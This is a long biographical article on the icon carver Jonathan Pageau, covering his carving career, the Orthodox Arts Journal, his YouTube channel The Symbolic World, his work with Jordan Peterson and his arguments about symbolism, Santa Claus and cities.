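# Jonathan Pageau, icon carver and founder of The Symbolic World

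## Icon carving and the Orthodox Arts Journal

Jonathan Pageau (born 1975) is a French-Canadian artist who carves icons for the Eastern Orthodox Church. He is much better known for interpreting religious symbolism on The Symbolic World, the YouTube channel, podcast and website he started after meeting the psychologist Jordan Peterson. He was already carving for bishops and parishes, and writing about the work for the online magazine Orthodox Arts Journal, several years before he made those videos. Most information about the early years comes from Pageau himself, and his accounts do not always agree with each other or with those of his friends.

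### What a carved icon is

An icon is a sacred image, made to a traditional pattern, that Orthodox Christians use in worship and prayer. They bow before it, kiss it, and burn candles and incense in front of it. In the eighth century, opponents called this the worship of inanimate objects. According to Smarthistory's *Icons, an introduction*, defenders answered that they honoured the icon in order to honour the holy person it shows. A council at Nicaea took their side in 787, and the Church settled the dispute in 843. Worshippers need to know whom they are addressing, so artists keep to recognisable types. For centuries they have shown Saint Paul as balding with a pointed beard.

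Icon carving is the making of icons in relief. The Second Council of Nicaea allowed icons of "colors, pebbles, or any other material that is fit", and Byzantine artists carved them in stone and ivory as well as painting them, though most people now picture an icon as egg tempera on a wooden panel. In Ancient Faith's *Orthodox Carving* (2014), a short radio interview, Pageau explained that the carver keeps the subject and composition of the painted icon but cuts the surface to different levels, so that the folds of a robe and the features of a face appear as shadow. George Bilak, a Serbian carver who later helped to train him, described the craft in *interview with george bilak fashioner* (2011) as "adding the third dimension to a pencil sketch of an icon".

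Pageau described his carving procedure in The Way of Beauty's *The Relief Carving of Jonathan Pageau*. He first makes a line drawing as detailed as a painter would need and transfers it to the stone with tracing paper. Next he cuts around the main shapes, leaving them raised with vertical, stepped edges. He then slopes those edges at varying angles to control the shadow, and adds detail inside the shapes.

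Light is hard to depict in carving, which relies on depth and shadow rather than the gold and white available to a painter. A patron who ordered a large Transfiguration, the Gospel scene in which Christ shines before three disciples, told Pageau she was curious to see how he would do it. In *Posts by Jonathan Pageau*, he wrote that her comment went to the core of what icon carving grapples with.

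### From Baptist painter to Orthodox convert

Pageau's birthplace is uncertain. Published summaries of his life give Montreal, but Pageau named the Eastern Townships, a region near the United States border about two hours from the city, in Ancient Faith's *The Inevitability of Re-enchantment* (2021), a long interview with the priest and podcaster Fr. Andrew Stephen Damick. His version deserves more weight because he was answering a direct question about where he came from. He was living in Montreal by then, which may explain the other version.

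Pageau's parents had left Catholicism for evangelical Christianity, and his father was a Baptist pastor who turned towards psychology. The family spent part of Pageau's teens in Wheaton, Illinois, where his father studied. Their home was argumentative and bookish. His brother Matthieu taught himself Hebrew and read rabbinical commentary, while Jonathan read postmodern philosophy.

Pageau knew early that he would be an artist, which was awkward for a Baptist. Nobody told him that painting was wrong, but he sensed what he called "a tacit hostility" towards the visual. He made that hostility his subject at Concordia University in Montreal, where he graduated with distinction in painting and drawing in the late 1990s according to Orthodox Arts Journal's *Jonathan Pageau*. He asked how a Protestant can make art, and he worked with the figures of Luther and Calvin. He painted the bronze serpent,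 which Moses lifts up in the desert to heal the Israelites and which a later king of Judah destroys because people have begun to burn incense to it. He wanted to know what separates an image that is raised from one that is destroyed. He also painted the Tower of Babel, as a structure that people keep building higher but that will not stand.

The paintings did not solve his problem. He told Damick that contemporary art is always a comment on something else, and that he found himself "making images about the problem of making images". He felt this as a spiritual crisis. At the time he was reading mystical texts from several traditions, some of which he later called "suspect", and these led him to the Church Fathers, the early Christian theologians. Gregory of Nyssa's life of Moses affected him strongly, as did "Tradition and Traditions", an essay by the Russian theologian Vladimir Lossky printed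 at the front of a book on icons. Pageau remembers weeping over the essay, and finds this funny now because it is so technical. Medieval art had shown him a language of visual signs, and he discovered that the Orthodox Church still used it. He was more or less persuaded before he first attended an Orthodox service, in a dark church during Lent. In a later review, which appears among Orthodox Arts Journal's *Posts Tagged ‘Jonathan Pageau’*, he called himself someone who "fled the contemporary art world to find a home in liturgical art", meaning art made for church services.

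### Learning to carve

Like many artists who convert, Pageau wanted to paint icons at once, while he was still a catechumen, a convert under instruction. In the early 2000s he could find no one to teach him how to build up the many layers of egg-yolk paint. But he did take classes in iconology, the study of what icons mean and how they serve worship, with Fr. Steven (or Stéphane) Bigham, a specialist in Quebec.

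Then his parents cut down a linden tree and offered him some of the wood. He decided to make a blessing cross, the hand cross a priest uses to bless people. He had no proper tools, so he cut the whole thing, including the outline, with X-Acto knives. It took a very long time and looked, he says, "pretty bad", but he keeps it as a reminder. He was too shy to show it to his priest, so somebody else did, and the priest told him to keep going. His parents bought him a small carving kit. His next project, very ambitious for a second attempt, was a triptych, an icon in three panels, showing Christ in glory with cherubim, the four Evangelists, the Mother of God and John the Baptist. It took months, and he learned a great deal from it.

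According to *A Carver’s Commission* (Pageau, 2012), Pageau carved his first wooden icons in 2002 and left for Africa in 2003, where he spent seven years in Congo and Kenya doing humanitarian work with craftspeople. He had hoped to carve there but mostly could not. In 2007 he came across Kisii stone, a Kenyan stone similar to soapstone but denser, in colours from cream to pink and deep yellow. Medieval ivories had always fascinated him more than Russian woodcarving, and the stone was a substitute for ivory, which he could not use. In 2009 he lived for several months among the Kisii carvers, in villages where so many men work the stone that broken carvings lie embedded in the dirt streets. He studied how their methods differed from woodcarving.

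Pageau's training began before he went to Africa, and his career began after he returned. Some summaries of his life instead place his study of iconology at the University of Sherbrooke after Africa, while dating his carving from 2003, the year he left Canada. But his 2012 article, the account closest to the events, dates his first carvings to a year before he left. He also remembers both Bigham's classes and the linden cross from his time as a catechumen. He may have studied further after his return. It is less clear whether the classes or the cross came first, because he has given both orders.

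Pageau came home in 2010 with a growing family and no income. The priest who had received him into the Church was now Bishop Irénée, and at their first meeting after Pageau's return the bishop asked him for a panagia, the pendant of the Mother of God that Orthodox bishops wear on the chest. He wanted it to show the Virgin of Pochaev, a famous icon that had been present at his consecration. Pageau traced a drawing onto Kisii stone and carved it, again mostly with craft-knife blades. He had contacted Bilak online, and sent him photographs of the work in progress for criticism. Bilak wrote at one stage that the Virgin looked like a cat, and at another that she looked as if she were on drugs. In *The Carved Miniatures of George Bilak*, Pageau (2012) names Bilak among the biggest influences on his miniatures. His remark in the earlier Ancient Faith interview that he "kind of figured out" carving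 on his own therefore somewhat overstates his independence.

He handed over the finished piece in a wrapping of paper and cardboard, worrying about technique. The bishop opened it, crossed himself and bowed.

Pageau had watched people do this in front of icons for years, but never to one he had spent days carving, and it overwhelmed him. In the 2012 article he compares the feeling to holding his son for the first time. Nine years later, he told Damick that the bishop "wasn't looking at my carving; he was looking at the Mother of God". He added that Picasso's paintings sell for millions, but nobody kisses them. An icon carver can make work that people kiss, but only if he gives up his name and the wish for a style of his own.

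Pageau's student paintings help explain why a single bow could decide his career. In them he had indirectly raised the question of whether a Christian may lift up an image. Now a bishop was praying with one, and attention was no longer on its maker. Both accounts of the scene are Pageau's own, so no second witness confirms it, but they agree on the gesture and its effect on him.

### Steatite, a headstone and the end of commissions

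By 2012 he was carving almost full time. He made crosses, panagias, wedding crowns, furniture with carved panels, and icons for homes and churches. He also made statues modelled on medieval work, mainly for Catholic patrons. He said that if an Orthodox patron asked for a statue, he would first try to find out why.

He most enjoyed working in steatite, or soapstone. He first thought using it was his own innovation, then learned that Byzantine carvers had used it constantly. The Met's *Icon with Christ Pantokrator*, a green steatite from about 1350 or later, is under seven centimetres square. Drawing on the art historian Loli Kalavrezou, Pageau (2014) explains in *Steatite Icons and Material Symbolism* that the Byzantines called the stone *amiantos*, "unspotted", a word their poets also used for the Virgin Mary. One poem blesses the sculptor's hand for cutting Christ into unspotted stone, as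 Christ came from an unspotted mother. Pageau uses the poem to answer colleagues who argue that the ancient Church cared only about the image and its subject, and that it doesn't matter how a workshop or factory produces it.

Andrew Gould, a friend of Pageau's who designs churches and church furnishings in South Carolina, commented on the article that modern taste has reversed. When he showed people one of Pageau's carvings in flawless stone, they took it for a plaster or resin cast; they preferred the pieces with veins and spots. Pageau agreed, and noted that his Kenyan stone has livelier veins than any stone the Greeks had.

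Gould has been central to Pageau's career. He found Pageau's first website, recommended him to clients and worked with him on liturgical objects. Their best-documented joint piece is the headstone of Fr. Matthew Baker, a young priest and father of six who died in a car accident on 1 March 2015. His widow asked for an icon of the Resurrection. Gould (2016) describes how they made it in *A Grave Cross for Father Matthew Baker*. He chose Pennsylvania bluestone, a hard grey sandstone, and based the outline on a sixteenth-century Russian wooden cross in which no line is quite straight. A computer-guided water jet cut the slab to that shape. Pageau drew the scene at full size, with Christ pulling Adam and Eve from their graves, and changed Christ's arms to fit the cross. He then carved for two weeks. The stone is six feet tall and weighs about 400 pounds, so four men turned it when needed. It is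 now in Swan Point Cemetery in Providence, Rhode Island.

Gould and Pageau both report that the widow wanted Adam to resemble her husband, but they differ on whether the likeness was deliberate. Gould writes that Pageau met the request "with subtlety and sensitivity", and captions a photograph of the face as modelled on the priest. Pageau told Damick that the idea made him uncomfortable, that he simply carved the icon, and that the likeness appeared without his intending it. He tells a similar story about an icon of Saint Irenaeus that came out looking like Bishop Irénée. Pageau has renounced portraiture and self-expression, which gives him a reason to remember it his way, but Gould could see only the result and not what Pageau intended.

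Pageau also taught carving. His first course for Hexaemeron, a Kentucky organisation that runs icon-making classes, lasted a week, and he put a version of his seminar online during the Covid restrictions. By early 2021 his waiting list was at least two years long, which he blamed on his sudden public profile and a flood that had driven his family from their house in 2019. He has since stopped taking commissions. According to Pageau Studios' *Traditional Patterns for Today*, he now works with a full-time assistant, David Gagnon, on "decorative carvings and designs" meant to advance steatite carving, and buyers can get original work only by subscribing through the membership site Patreon.

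### How old is Orthodox carving?

Many Orthodox Christians have never seen a carved icon, and some suspect it is a Western import. Pageau answers with historical examples. Carved sarcophagi showing Christ and the Apostles are among the earliest Christian images. Ivory carving flourished under the emperor Justinian in the sixth century and continued after the dispute over images. In the tenth century, royal families owned folding ivory icons for private prayer. Russian pilgrims carried small reliefs because these did not scratch. By his account, serious hostility to carved icons dates only from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, when some Orthodox thinkers defined themselves against the West.

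He has good independent support for the Byzantine part of this. Galardi (2025), in *The Relief Icon in Byzantium*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania, examines relief icons from the ninth to the fifteenth century in marble, ivory, gems, wood and precious metal. She finds that they were prominent in public and private devotion, and that wear on some of them shows worshippers touched them. She rejects the old view that Byzantium turned against sculpture for fear of idolatry, and places relief at the centre of its religious life. This claim is, if anything, stronger than Pageau's. Her period excludes the early sarcophagi and the later Russian carving, so those parts of his case need other evidence.

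Pageau's story about Peter the Great is less well supported. He said that Peter banned carvings from churches and had them burned because they were not Western enough. The Synod, the governing body of the Russian Church, did issue a ban in 1722. But Posternak, in *Limits of the Permitted*, finds that it did not cover the iconostasis, the screen of icons in front of the altar, and that sculpture on these screens became widespread in Peter's time. Pageau named no source for the burning or for the tsar's motive.

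Pageau claims much less for free-standing statues than for relief carvings. The English icon maker Aidan Hart, whose advice he sought early on, draws the same distinction in *Can Statuary Act as Icon?* (2013), which finds a long Orthodox tradition of relief but very little free-standing sculpture. Pageau says the Church has no official position on statues, and cites two saints whom Russians depicted almost exclusively in that form. In *The Symbolic Differences Between Icons, Carvings and Statues*, he reports the main argument against statues, which he tentatively credits to Nicodemus the Hagiorite, an Athonite monk who compiled Church law. The argument is that a statue is no longer an image of something else and has become the thing itself.

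### The Orthodox Arts Journal and "The Recovery of the Arts"

The Orthodox Arts Journal went online in June 2012. It covers visual art, music, ceremony and liturgical texts, with news, profiles of living artists and essays on theory. Pageau said its purpose was to encourage Orthodox artists, mostly in America, at a time when parishes were buying cheap, mass-produced furnishings. The journal also brought in work, as when an early reader who had bought a painted Saint Michael from another of its artists returned in September 2012 to ask Pageau for a carved one.

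Gould should count as the founder of the Orthodox Arts Journal. A launch notice, *The Orthodox Arts Journal opens its doors* (2012), credits him alone, as does the journal's *Mission Statement*. Pageau also credited Gould in his earlier radio interview, adding that the two had discussed the idea for some time. In 2021, however, he told Damick that "we also founded the Orthodox Arts Journal together". The earlier evidence is better and unanimous, but Pageau's later claim has some basis, since he took part in those early discussions, wrote the article that welcomed the first readers, and became an editor.

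That article was the first in a series of three. Pageau (2012), in *The Recovery of the Arts*, begins with the Greek word *techne*, which covered both art and craft and meant knowledge applied to making. The ancients distrusted it. Genesis credits metalwork and musical instruments to the descendants of Cain, and the craftsman who made the vessels for Solomon's Temple was half foreign. Pageau borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that making, at its best, reveals something, and argues that the modern world has split *techne* into fine art and technology. Fine art kept personal expression but lost every use except, perhaps, prestige. Technology is still useful, but its makers have lost any sense that making reveals something. The inventor of a better microchip, for example, does not ask whether it will end up in a video game or a missile.

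In the next instalment, *The Recovery of the Arts (pt.2)*, Pageau (2012) traces this doubleness to the "garments of skin" that God gives Adam and Eve after the fall. The Church Fathers read these as everything that people add to their nature to protect themselves from death, including cities and crafts. Drawing on the postmodern reading of his youth, Pageau borrows from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida the idea that such additions both cure and poison. Matches, for example, make it easy to light a fire, but hardly anyone can now light one without them. He also pairs Noah's Ark with the Tower of Babel, which he had painted as a student. Craft saves the world from the flood, and in the next story men use bricks and mortar to try to make themselves equal to God. Later, the Gospels call Christ a *tekton*, or artisan, and the Bible ends in a city instead of a garden.

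Pageau (2012), in *The Recovery of The Arts (pt.3)*, distinguishes the Ark from the Tower by arguing that anything added from outside stays healthy as long as it points back to its centre, which for a Christian is Christ. In a church, this means that Christ belongs in the dome or the apse, ornament must not compete with the shape of the object, and a singer's flourishes must not obscure the words. He conceded that the principle might sound tautological. It works well in a church building, where everyone agrees on the centre, but gives much less guidance about a novel or a landscape. The biblical argument is also selective, because Pageau never mentions Bezalel, the maker of the tabernacle, in the series. Exodus describes Bezalel as filled with the spirit of God for craftsmanship, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Bible is suspicious of craft.

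Pageau's target was the same fourteen years later. Theopolis' *The Christian Imagination and the Question of Autonomous Art* announced his lecture at the University of Toronto on 24 October 2026, the first in an annual series named after the architect Antoni Gaudí. In their summary, the organisers attack "art for art's sake", as he did in 2012, and repeat his complaint about prestige. They are more explicit about the remedy, saying that art must do more than depict biblical scenes or convey a moral, because liturgy and sacrament have to drive the arts from within and shape their forms. By that standard, a gallery picture of the Crucifixion could be as autonomous as an abstract canvas. This is a demanding position to bring to Theopolis, a group that wants Catholic art in Ontario's public life and a meeting of sacred and secular. It also bears on Pageau's own studio, which now sells decorative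 carvings to subscribers, along with prints and clothing that have no liturgical use.

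## The Symbolic World and Jordan Peterson

Pageau is on YouTube because of Jordan Peterson, a psychologist who taught at the University of Toronto, and YouTube brought him the subscribers he can sell to. The two met in 2016, the year Peterson became famous. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Jordan Peterson*, he had been putting lectures online since 2013, and on 27 September 2016 he uploaded a video attacking Bill C-16, a federal bill on gender identity. The controversy that followed made him known well beyond Canada.

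### How the channel began

Pageau heard Peterson on the radio, recognised some of his own ideas and wrote to him. He told Damick in the Ancient Faith interview that Peterson was not yet famous, so they must have met before the Bill C-16 video or soon after it. Peterson wanted to interview him about art. Pageau expected the talk to drift towards monsters, strangers, death and everything else he calls "the margin", and he wrote in *Jordan Peterson, Religious Symbolism and Popular Culture*, published in Orthodox Arts Journal, that it did. The first half of the interview soon had more than 84,000 views. In the second half they discussed Pepe the Frog, a cartoon meme that had become infamous during Donald Trump's first election campaign.

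For a while in 2016 and 2017, Pageau got daily emails from atheists who told him that his way of talking about scripture and icons was bringing people back to faith. He could not answer them all, so he made videos. Only Pageau has described these emails, but in *The Patterns of Tradition*, the theologian Peter Bouteneff (2021) mentions the many atheists among Pageau's fans.

Writers disagree about when the videos began. Darrick Taylor, a historian who belongs to Pageau's online community, gives 2015 in Crisis Magazine's *Jordan Peterson and the Apocalypse* (2024). That seems to conflict with Pageau's account, in which he made the videos to answer letters he received after meeting Peterson. Brad East, a theologian, writes in Christianity Today's *Digital Lectors for a Postliterate Age* (2024) that Pageau gathered a following "over the last seven years", which suggests 2017. East is imprecise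 about other details (he calls Pageau the founder of the Orthodox Arts Journal), but 2017 fits the rest of the evidence. In June 2018 The Federalist, an American conservative magazine, reported that Pageau had "begun to gain a following". The podcast had reached episode 337 by 13 April 2024, according to TuneIn's *The Symbolic World*. At one episode a week, it would have started in the autumn of 2017.

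The channel had about 86,000 subscribers when Bouteneff recorded his interview and well over 100,000 when he posted it, around April 2021. Damick said it had over 90,000 in an interview with Pageau that aired in March 2021, though they seem to have recorded it around Christmas. Ralston College later reported nearly 300,000 in an undated profile.

### Symbols and frames

Pageau defines symbolism as "the manner in which we gather disparate things so that they become one", based on the Greek word for symbol, which means things thrown together. He gives the example of two rivers joining into one. Most people instead think of a symbol as a sign that stands for something else.

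Pageau's argument starts from the idea that the world contains more than anyone can take in. He told Damick in the Ancient Faith interview that one drop of water sliding down a window is as complex as a whole human life. To notice anything, a person has to care enough about it to pick it out, and people do this using patterns such as inside and outside, centre and edge, above and below, beginning and end. Pageau finds the same patterns in the opening chapters of Genesis, where God calls an ordered world out of a formless one, and thinks creation in this sense is still going on.

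Pageau argues that facts come after a frame, which directs people's attention. CNN and Fox News cover the same events but show their viewers different worlds because their frames differ. He says Google and Facebook ran into the same problem when they had to decide what should come first in a search or a feed. Science also needs a frame, since somebody must supply its categories and purpose. Someone can "follow the science" whether they want to torture people or help them.

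Few philosophers would dispute that people select before they describe, but Pageau also holds that one frame is built into the world and that it is the one in Genesis. People may need some frame without either of these being true. He says that ideologues have imposed an upside-down "false hierarchy" on modern culture, so he needs a way to tell true hierarchies from false ones. The drop of water example doesn't provide one, because people can pick out facts just as well with a false frame. He usually appeals to coherence, arguing that the same pattern turns up in scripture, church buildings, the liturgy and, he says, every known culture, and that societies that drop it collapse. These claims about history need historical evidence.

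### "Most of the time, the earth is flat"

Pageau published his most provocative example two years before he met Peterson. In *Most of The Time The Earth Is Flat*, Pageau (2014) accepts that modern astronomy is technically accurate and points out that medieval scholars already believed the earth was a sphere. He objects to putting the astronomical picture before the one people experience. Without a machine, nobody sees the earth as a ball floating in a void. People live on ground that does not move, under a sun that rises, and they pray to a Father who is "in heaven". In the seventeenth century, he argues, people decided that what they saw through a telescope was truer than what they saw without one. He connects that decision to a family sitting at a table today, each looking at a screen.

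A reader called Howard thought this was nonsense. Physics has no privileged frame of reference, he wrote, and people choose whichever suits the problem: the cabin for a packet of pretzels tossed on a plane, the sun for a probe to Mars. This is close to Pageau's remark that several cosmologies can exist side by side. Their real disagreement was over what heliocentrism could be blamed for. Howard and a second reader, who signed as Nonnéthe, asked how learning that the earth goes round the sun had led to nuclear war or loneliness. Nonnéthe added that theories have shaped how people experience the world in every age, including the Middle Ages.

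Pageau answered Howard poorly, quoting a passage from Heidegger and saying he was sorry Howard had "no idea what I am talking about". In *Where is Heaven?*, Pageau (2014) promised to slow down after the "furious comments" and cited Pavel Florensky, a Russian priest who used relativity in 1922 to argue that a coherent model could take the earth as its fixed point. Florensky's argument helps with the physics but does not address how the telescope led to the screen. Two months later, in *Heaven Is Round. Earth Is Square*, Pageau (2014) warned against the opposite mistake of treating heaven and earth as only metaphors.

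His claim grew stronger with time. In 2018 he described a talk in Pennsylvania as a "full frontal assault on the Copernican revolution", and he told Damick that seeing the sun come up is among the most real experiences anyone can have, while the astronomer's account comes second. He is right that a sunrise is not an illusion, but learning what causes it does not make it one, so he has less need to rank the experience above the explanation than he thinks.

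### How Santa Claus exists

Pageau's best-known argument comes from a 2018 video, the text of which he later published as *Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy Exist (Transcript)* (Pageau, 2023). He starts with a claim he often hears from atheists, that they outgrew Santa Claus, then the tooth fairy, then God. He replies that Santa Claus obviously exists, and that the only question is in what manner.

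Pageau says a person is made of parts that something holds together as one being. Even clothes and photographs can belong to that being. Santa also has parts, such as songs, films, decorations and men in red suits, though they are more scattered. If a man called Joe plays Santa at a mall, the child on his lap is talking to Santa, and Santa answers. If Joe started talking about his divorce or his car payments, the child would stop recognising Santa, and Joe would no longer be part of Santa's body. When a child writes to the North Pole, Martha at the post office types the reply, but Pageau says she is no more its author than a mouth is the author of what a person says.

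He had tried the idea out at home. His daughter, then seven or eight, was crushed to learn that he put the money under her pillow. He asked her why anyone would pay for a tooth, and she said it was because of the tooth fairy. He then asked whether the tooth fairy was making him do it. She was delighted, and soon wanted to do the same for somebody else.

Pageau told Damick that the important part of the video is the end, where he turns to cities. When a resident writes to the city, he says, the city writes back, even though a clerk types the letter. A judge speaks for the state, and something has gone wrong if he gives his private opinions instead. Pageau takes this to be what the Bible means by the angels of cities. He also points to a video of a mall Santa who refused to promise a boy a toy gun. One man was offended by it while trying to debunk Pageau. Pageau says this shows that the man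 knew who Santa is and that this one was failing him.

Pageau is right about much of this. No single performer invented Santa's character or can change it at will, and a city keeps its laws and debts after the people who made them have died. But he uses "exists" so broadly that it rules out very little. His examples of things that do not exist are square circles and dry water, which are impossible. He skips the things atheists have in mind, such as unicorns, which are possible but not there. A child who asks whether Santa is real wants to know whether somebody comes in the night, and Pageau never told his own children that anybody did.

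The scene at the mall doesn't require a higher being either. Joe, the child and the manager all know how Santa behaves, and each expects the others to know it, which is enough to explain why Joe keeps quiet about his divorce and why people get angry at a mean Santa. Everything would look the same if a spirit were speaking through Joe. To tell the two explanations apart, Pageau would need a case in which a city perceived or decided something that nobody could trace to its people, records and rules.

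One of his supporters asked him for almost exactly that in Petersonsphere's *Do Principalities Have Will and Perception?*, an undated transcript. The supporter asks whether Santa, or the angel of a city, has any perception or agency apart from the people who act for it. Pageau answers with the example of a broken swing. A citizen notices it and tells a city employee, who tells a department head, who checks the budget, and a decision comes back down. If the city ignores the swing for long enough, the neighbours organise against it, much as an ignored stubbed toe can eventually threaten the whole body. The example describes well how a city learns things, but it doesn't answer the question of whether the city's angel can perceive or act apart from people, because people carry out every step.

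Pageau's best defence is that a person also consists of parts, so anyone who reduces a city to its citizens should also reduce a person to organs. But unlike a toe, a clerk has a view of what she is doing and can resign. Each of us also knows from feeling pain that we have a mind, and nobody has that kind of evidence about Montreal. The comparison allows that a city could have a mind but gives no reason to think it does.

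The problem is more serious for angels. Pageau told Damick that God set hierarchies of beings over the world to manage parts of it, and such beings would not depend on human institutions like the parks department. If the angel of a city exists only through its people, it is hardly an angel in the biblical sense. If it exists without them, swings and letters are no evidence for it. People acting together show only that they can coordinate, often through roles much older than themselves. Belief in anything more, including the egregores of Pageau's later talks on artificial intelligence, needs other grounds, and Pageau has some in scripture and tradition. He also denies that God is like Santa, and says that people can reason from one to the other only "by very shaky analogy". That limit is sensible, but it leaves the atheist he set out to answer with little reason to change his mind.

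Not all of Pageau's colleagues agree with him about Santa. In *Animating Spirit*, an article on Pageau's website, Grondin (2023) notes that Peterson talks about Santa as a game between parents and children and that Pageau goes further. Grondin then goes beyond Pageau by defending the Elf on the Shelf. Cormac Jones, the site's chief editor, published the article and promptly recorded a discussion among sceptics. He did not agree with Grondin or with an earlier contributor who had extended the Santa argument, and he did not want readers to think there was "one party line".

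### "Symbolism happens"

Pageau argues that a Bible story can be symbolic and also describe a real event, a view he sums up in the slogan "Symbolism happens". When he was young, he met Christians who grew hostile if anyone found too much meaning in a passage, because they felt this implied that the event had not happened. Sceptics make the same assumption when they point out that Jesus resembles the gods of other myths. Pageau says he is "cheering for that", because if such patterns are part of how reality works, real events will have the shape of stories.

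Pageau applied this to his family's flood in 2019. People had built too far out behind dykes, with some corruption involved, and the water came in. Strangers then helped the family, which reminded him of the Egyptians giving the Hebrews gifts as the Hebrews left Egypt.

The reply rebuts the argument that a meaningful story must be invented. It doesn't support the conclusion that such a story really happened, because a novelist can give an invented flood the same structure. Deciding whether there was an exodus from Egypt still requires evidence.

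### Working with Peterson

Pageau and Peterson's work together consists mostly of conversations. On 23 May 2022, Pageau hosted Peterson's lecture in Montreal. He opened it with the story of how they met, according to Peterson's *262. Beyond Order Jordan B. Peterson Montreal*. That August, Pageau and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke talked with Peterson at Peterson's home about perception and the God of the Hebrew Bible. The three had never talked in person before, according to The Daily Wire's *Deeper Yet Into The Weeds* (2022). A month later, Pageau and Peterson discussed whether meaning is self-evident with Murray, a British political commentator, in The Daily Wire's *Douglas Murray and Jonathan Pageau* (2022). In November 2024, they discussed Pageau's latest fairy tale and Peterson's recent conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins in The Daily Wire's *Beyond Dawkins* (2024).

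He also took part in Peterson's seminar on the Book of Exodus, which the Daily Wire, an American conservative media company, began releasing in late 2022. Peterson was the "mystery guest" at the second Symbolic World Summit, held in Tarpon Springs, Florida, from 29 February to 2 March 2024. He took over the questions after another speaker's talk on the Resurrection and discussed sacrifice with Pageau on the last day. Taylor, who was there, guessed that 200 to 300 people came, and several told him they had found Pageau through Peterson.

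The Alliance for Responsible Citizenship (ARC) is a London organisation that Peterson helped found in 2023. It holds international conferences for politicians, business people and writers, most of them conservative. Pageau spoke at ARC in 2026 about artificial intelligence. The Australian magazine Overland mocked ARC for choosing an acronym that recalls Noah's ark while railing against "apocalyptic ideology", and said its real enemies were "the usual culture war suspects". Pageau is also fond of the ark and wrote about it in 2012.

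Pageau has had doubts about the partnership. He first saw Peterson as a bridge from the secular world to Christianity, but as Peterson's fame grew, he began to worry that Christians might cross it the other way. "God protect me if I participated in that," he told Damick. He settled on comparing Peterson to Cyrus, the Persian king who told the Jews to rebuild their Temple but did not worship their God. Nickel (2023) argues more harshly in *Jordan Peterson's Confusion over Religious Symbolism* that Peterson recommends religious belief as a defence against a new dark age but does not believe in what he preaches. Pageau has also refused the label "intellectual dark web", which some of his listeners applied to him, Peterson and other dissenting commentators.

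### Admirers and critics

Most of the journalists who have written about Pageau at length are Christians, and they like him. The warmest is Rod Dreher, an American conservative and fellow Orthodox convert, who called him a prophet in a March 2024 article for The European Conservative about Pageau's four-part Daily Wire series. In the series, Pageau says that every healthy culture needs margins, as a cathedral needs gargoyles on the outside, but that the modern West has moved the gargoyles to the altar. He calls this "the tyranny of the exception" and offers Pride month as his main example because, he says, it has become the West's chief common festival. Instead of a political remedy, he proposes that people put their own worship in order, then their families, and build arks.

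Dreher recognised his own book *The Benedict Option* in that advice, which may account for some of his enthusiasm. He says that once people grasp Pageau's pattern they "see it everywhere", and he finds it in migration policy, the treatment of farmers, military recruitment and the papacy of Francis. He means this as praise, but a pattern that fits so many things so easily is hard to disprove, and Dreher never looks for a society that honoured its margins and still held together.

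East is also friendly. He calls Pageau a "digital lector", after the people who read scripture aloud in early churches, and says that Pageau's followers, many of them alienated young men, discover that the Bible is not boring. He lists Bishop Robert Barron, a Catholic with a large online ministry, among Pageau's well-known fans. Taylor went to the summit wary of personality cults and came away recommending the movement. He made only small criticisms, saying that Peterson made all sacrifice sound bloody and that another speaker was wrong to say the West was turning pagan again. But he advised Catholics wavering in their faith to stay away, since most of the speakers were Orthodox. Mark Vernon, in *How to be Christian*, a commentary on one of the conversations with Peterson, shifts the emphasis from climbing hierarchies to their collapse into a single unity.

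The toughest objections so far have come in the comments, from Howard and Nonnéthe in 2014 and from the supporter who asked about angels.

### The last rebellion

Pageau set out his current programme in the September/October 2026 issue of the Christian magazine Touchstone, in an essay based on a talk of 26 September 2025. In *This Is the Day*, he says that art has run on novelty for over a century, with each school overthrowing the last, and that the same habit has now reached personal identity, so that people think they must be different to be anyone. He calls this "a self-devouring monster" and argues that a culture cannot have a tradition of rebellion, because eventually only rebellion is left to rebel against.

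At that point, he argues, things turn over, as when a clown mocks the king and then slips on his own banana peel. Pageau's brother Matthieu calls this the "double inversion", and Pageau says he began to see it around 2019 or 2020, when comedians and other subversive figures took up traditional ideas. He gives two more examples from social media: a man who announced in 2021 that he was "super straight", and the "trad wives" who film themselves in modest clothes holding babies. He grants that these look silly, but says that normality always comes back ironically at first.

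This makes the theory very hard to refute, because a joke counts as support for it just as a serious conversion would. Earlier, in 2021, Pageau's chief example was the rapper Kanye West, who had become a Christian and was calling for prayer in political advertisements. Pageau said people should watch West without taking him seriously. In late 2022 West publicly praised Hitler, which did not fit the return to normality that Pageau had in mind.

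Pageau's other example was himself: he told Damick that an icon carver is now "the most transgressive artist that can exist", because the art world does not accept anything so ordinary. The Touchstone essay's subtitle calls on readers to "Remember, Celebrate & Create", and much of what Pageau has created since he became famous consists of retellings of old stories, printed by his own press, rather than carvings.

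## Books with his brother and fairy tales for children

Pageau's storybooks grew out of years of conversation with his older brother, Matthieu, that began when they were teenagers. Matthieu drew on the Hebrew Bible and rabbinical commentary, while Jonathan came to draw on Gregory of Nyssa and the seventh-century monk Maximus the Confessor. Speaking to Ancient Faith, Jonathan cited Maximus for the idea that each human being is a small version of the cosmos.

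Matthieu led initially, and he was the first to put their ideas into a book. He alone wrote *The Language of Creation*, a commentary on the early chapters of Genesis, and Jonathan introduced it as his brother's when they discussed it on The Symbolic World. Matthieu published it himself. Goodreads gives the date as 29 May 2018 and the length as 354 pages. According to Dan Sherven, who interviewed Matthieu for the Archdiocese of Regina, it reached 150th place among all books on Amazon after Matthieu appeared on Peterson's podcast.

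Matthieu has not followed his brother into the Orthodox Church. According to the notes to the podcast interview *Matthieu Pageau*, he leans towards both Orthodoxy and Catholicism but will not choose between them until he has settled certain questions.

### Heaven and earth in *The Language of Creation*

Genesis opens with God creating the heavens and the earth, which Matthieu reads as meaning and matter. Symbolic Notes' *Heaven and Earth* quotes his definitions of raw earth as "matter without meaning" and pure heaven as "spiritual meaning without corporeal existence". In his reading, heaven gives matter a purpose, and matter makes that purpose visible. He calls their union "knowledge", which fits the use of the verb in Genesis, where Adam "knew" Eve and she conceived.

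When Sherven asked him to define heaven, Matthieu was reluctant and gave examples instead. Newton's formula for force is "kind of nothing" to someone who only looks at it, but a physics student who has applied it many times sees how much it explains. A blueprint explains a house and gives the builders something to aim at. His favourite comparison is a seed, which looks like a grain of sand and is worth nothing until somebody plants it. For the same reason, he thinks Christians are wrong to treat heaven as the only thing that matters.

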